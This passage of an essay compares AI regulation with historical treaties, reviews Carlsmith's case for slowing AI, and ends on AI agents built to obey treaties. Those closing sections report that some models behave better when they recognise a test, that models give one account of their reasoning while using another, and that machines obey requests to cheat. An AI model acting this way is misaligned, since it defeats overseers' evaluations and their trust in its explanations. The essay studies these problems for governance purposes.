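| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few dozen states | High at declared sites, low elsewhere | Very large, including protection from invasion | An ally's protection | A city or more | Years before the first bomb, minutes after a launch | Slow |
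| US income tax | Over 100 million taxpayers | High for wages, low for cash | Money | Legal deductions | Tiny | Years | Slow |
| Prohibition | Anyone with sugar and yeast | Low, since customers kept quiet | Large profits | Poor | Small | Years | Slow |

These entries are rough judgements. Nuclear weapons are the only case where a single violation clearly brings a very large gain and can also do very great harm. The treaty has still worked fairly well, partly because a first bomb takes years to build, which gives other governments time to act.

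Three targets of AI regulation look very different from one another on the same features.

| Feature | Training at the frontier | Use of openly released models | Everyday commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break the rule | A few dozen companies and governments | Anyone with a suitable computer | Millions of firms |
| Visibility of a violation | High at large data centres, low at small sites | Very low | Low from outside, though staff and customers may complain |
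| Gain from breaking it | Very large | From amusement to large criminal profits | Lower costs |
| Legal substitutes | Older or narrower AI | Online services that the developer monitors | Compliant software or human staff |
| Harm from one violation | Disputed, possibly global | Usually small, possibly catastrophic | Usually limited to one firm's customers |
| Time to respond | Months while a project grows, perhaps hours afterwards | Too late to recall the model | Weeks to years |
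| Change in the technology | Very fast | Very fast | Fast |
| Closest historical case | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Prohibition, or biological weapons for the worst misuse | Income tax |

### Training at the frontier

Training frontier AI models, like building nuclear bombs, requires a scarce physical input, and few organisations can do it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that parts of nuclear governance may suit AI if AI threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. He gives the most weight to physical assets because nuclear secrets leaked and other countries could rediscover them, so governments concentrated on controlling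 uranium, plutonium, missiles and tests.

AI chips and models are harder to control than nuclear material in some ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues point out that chips give off no radiation and that a developer can release a trained model's weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel. A thief can also copy stolen weights without limit, which is impossible with stolen plutonium.

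A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but a company that stops frontier training may have to give up better medical research tools along with better cyberweapons, because the same model can be used for both. The chemical weapons treaty is a closer comparison, since its inspectors work inside a large civilian industry without shutting it down.

Governments also had a clearer reason to fear nuclear weapons. Vermeer observes that Hiroshima and later bomb tests gave people a vivid idea of the danger, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even shared fear didn't lead to an agreement at first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the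 plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. China might be equally suspicious of an American proposal to freeze AI while American companies were ahead.

### Openly released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a rule on how people use the model has to bind everyone with a copy. Prohibition agents faced a similar problem, because people could make alcohol at home.

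Encryption, as Vermeer describes it, is an even closer match to AI because it is also software. Strong encryption was almost entirely a government matter until the 1970s, when academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared losing access to them. It tried to stop public funding of the research and failed. Then, for about two decades, the government classified encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones.

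Vermeer thinks these controls very probably slowed the spread of strong encryption. But determined users, who may have been the people the agency worried about most, still got it. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Some products included a deliberately weak "export-grade" mode, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice in 2023, long after the government had lifted most of the controls. Vermeer warns policymakers against relying heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

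The warning applies mainly to models that are already public. A rule against releasing a dangerous model binds only the few developers able to train one, so it is a form of upstream control. It stops working once the model is released, because the developer can't recall copies people have made, as happened with the hacking program ARTEX.

For AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer suggests borrowing from genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on norms with help from trusted scientific bodies. This is his least convincing comparison. The pause on recombinant DNA worked in a small profession with shared concerns about safety, and He Jiankui's later violation of the norm against editing embryos harmed few people. Users of open models don't belong to one profession, and a terrorist wouldn't care about professional norms. If an open model could help a terrorist make a pathogen,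 the biological weapons treaty would be the better comparison, because its violations are also hard to detect and may be catastrophic.

Vermeer himself doubts that a pause on AI would succeed as long as experts disagree about the risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause. Developers ignored it, including many who had signed it.

### Everyday commercial use

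A bank that uses biased software to judge loan applications may harm thousands of people, but regulators can fine it, compensate the victims and make it change the software. Meanwhile, other banks' compliance is still valuable. So for most commercial uses of AI, as with tax, one violator is not enough to defeat the regulation.

Tax records also suggest how to raise compliance, since people rarely misreport income that someone else reports too. If the companies that sell hiring software had to tell New York City which employers use it and how, the city could check those employers' judgement of whether its hiring law covers them.

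Unlike taxpayers, who make separate mistakes, thousands of firms may rely on the same few AI models, so a single flaw could put all of them in breach on the same day. Aviation and nuclear power have more experience with this kind of risk. Several works in Hatz's review recommend copying these industries' systems for reporting accidents and near misses, and requiring developers to show that risks are below a set level before they proceed. She finds these works quite optimistic about regulation within one country.

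For AI uses with minimal risks, Vermeer would follow the example of the internet, whose technical standards come mostly from private organisations working by consensus. He notes that the internet's early designers saw no overt danger to human safety or national security, while people have worried about AI's dangers to both from the beginning.

### Rules that have to keep changing

A tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage now as it did when governments signed the ozone treaty, so a fixed limit in tonnes remains about as protective. A fixed limit on computing power becomes less restrictive as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep prohibiting the same system.

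Countries have a poor record of revising treaties this often. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, whose members coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses. Members update the control lists by consensus at a yearly meeting. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia obstructed updates, so other members introduced controls outside the arrangement. They couldn't expel Russia because the rules contain no procedure for expelling a member. An agreement on AI could become obsolete in the same way if its rules let one member veto updates.

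Inspections can also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the treaty. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, mainly citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other as well as before. Such a gap is worrying even when weapons take years to build. It would be more dangerous with AI if a hidden project needed only months to catch up, because the project could do so before inspections resumed.

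Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement needs strong verification and an expert staff that can keep up with the technology. They also suggest sharing the benefits of AI to attract members, as the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies do with peaceful technology. The advice is sensible, but five agreements are too few to show why some worked better than others. Wasil and colleagues credit inspections for the nuclear and chemical treaties' better record, but biological weapons are also harder to inspect. When the United States rejected a plan for biological weapons inspections in 2001, its negotiator objected that a violator could still hide significant work at undeclared sites.

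### Objections to analogies, and the use of base rates

Many critics think that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for comparisons to be useful. Hatz lists their main reasons: AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two aren't closely alike. Theories of deterrence give researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, and researchers can also learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The Baruch Plan also shows that governments have seriously considered very ambitious proposals.

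Hatz's evidence for this is somewhat one-sided, because she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Researchers who considered the analogy worthless had little reason to write such works. Her reply is also modest, since an analogy can suggest ideas and warnings without showing how likely an AI treaty is to succeed.

Some works in her review raise more general problems with historical analogies. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see what difference the treaty made, and the surviving records may be biased. People can also choose the analogy that suits them, such as the ozone treaty if they support regulation or Prohibition if they oppose it.

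One answer is to use base rates, meaning how often something has happened across a group of similar cases. No case has to match AI exactly, and counting every case in the group makes it harder to pick only the one that suits an argument. The five treaties on ozone, chemical weapons, biological weapons, whaling and nuclear weapons each had at least one serious violation. Anyone who expects a worldwide AI treaty to have none needs a reason to think it would be different.

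However, base rates depend heavily on which countries are counted. The six breaches of nuclear safeguards agreements since 1970, among roughly 186 members, come to about one every nine years. At the same rate per member, a treaty with five members would have about one breach every 350 years. But most of the 186 had little nuclear industry and no wish for a bomb, whereas an AI treaty would mainly have to restrain the states most able and eager to build advanced AI.

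The figure for states that wanted a bomb is far less reassuring. Vermeer counts ten that have built one, between a quarter and a third of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states started or considered. This share is too high as an estimate of how often states would break a treaty, because only North Korea built its bomb after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The best estimate for a small AI treaty probably lies between these extremes, which is a very wide range.

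Base rates don't help us estimate the risk of the worst possible outcome, a violation that kills everyone. Nobody would be alive to record one, so its absence from history is weak evidence that it can't happen.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the world should prepare to slow AI development if safety requires it. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He reasons that making AI safe takes time, and that if researchers don't have enough time before each more powerful generation of AI arrives, people could permanently lose control of these systems.

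Carlsmith questions the common belief that each country would race whatever its rivals did. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. To see what follows, let a surviving world led by your country be worth 1, one led by the rival u, and extinction 0. If the rival is racing, winning the race is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth 0.4u, so you should race. If the rival is holding back, racing is still worth 0.5. Holding back is worth

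0.9 × (1 + u)/2,

assuming that a world shared by both countries is worth the average of the other two. This is more than 0.5 whenever u is above 1/9. A government would therefore hold back if its rival did, unless it thought a world led by the rival was worth less than a ninth of one led by itself.

With these numbers, mutual restraint is self-enforcing, like driving on the right. But a government can't see a rival's hidden project the way a Swedish driver in 1967 could see which side oncoming cars were on. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a leader who didn't believe in the danger might race regardless of what others did.

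Carlsmith thinks a large coalition controlling chips could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If the leader paused and this trend continued, a violator with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would take much longer, partly because it assumes that having fewer chips would slow the project's research. Carlsmith also expects a pause to slow progress in algorithms, though he doesn't say by how much.

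His reservations are substantial:

- **Secrets.** Within one country, a neutral agency could examine each company's evidence of safety in confidence. Between rivals, each government would expect the other's inspectors to pass on what they learned.
- **Power.** A body strong enough to stop AI projects everywhere could abuse its position, and searching for secret research could require frightening levels of surveillance.
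- **Rivals.** Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states, which could use AI to make their own power permanent.
- **Delay.** Safe superintelligence might prevent many deaths, so waiting for it has a cost.

The harm from delay is the easiest of these to estimate. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of some other catastrophe ending civilization at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He gives no comparable estimate for the danger of concentrated power, one of his central concerns. He therefore supports serious work on restraint, but accepts that some versions could do more harm than good.

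### AI systems that obey treaties themselves

States that broke past treaties needed people to do it, and some of those people revealed the violations, including defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme. If a government used AI agents instead, fewer people could expose it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on how states could bind their own AI agents, argues that agents built only to be loyal wouldn't have moral objections or fear prosecution, and would be less likely to leak. It cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated a task to a machine, and in which machines obeyed requests to cheat more often than people did.

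The article proposes agents that follow their user's instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. It adapts an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for law-following AI, which would refuse to break the law in general. One simple version would work like this:

1. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent looks for possible conflicts with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible interpretations.
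3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty has set up.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach. If the chance is above an agreed level, it refuses and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

An agent would refuse its government's order to attack a power grid protected by the treaty, even if no inspector were watching. Similarly, the speed limiter on a British lorry works even when the driver is in a hurry.

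AI developers can't yet make agents this reliable. The article describes tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of international law, then used a different method to reach their answers. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. An agent might also reason that the treaty binds states and not software, though governments could close that loophole by naming the agents in the text.

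Better engineering wouldn't help with those who refuse to use such agents. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work. A state that rejects the treaty has no reason to install the restriction, and a state that signs could secretly keep an unrestricted copy. The article notes that if a treaty covered only some agents, a government could give a forbidden task to another department's agent. Inspectors would still have to find every important agent and check that it was running the approved version. They can do this with lorries and their limiters, but a covert AI project would be hidden from them.

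Law-following agents could make a bigger difference in everyday commerce. If most businesses rented their agents from a few developers, those developers could make millions of users' agents follow tax and consumer law, much as employers withhold tax from their workers' wages. A business that wanted to cheat could still download an open model and train it to ignore those laws.
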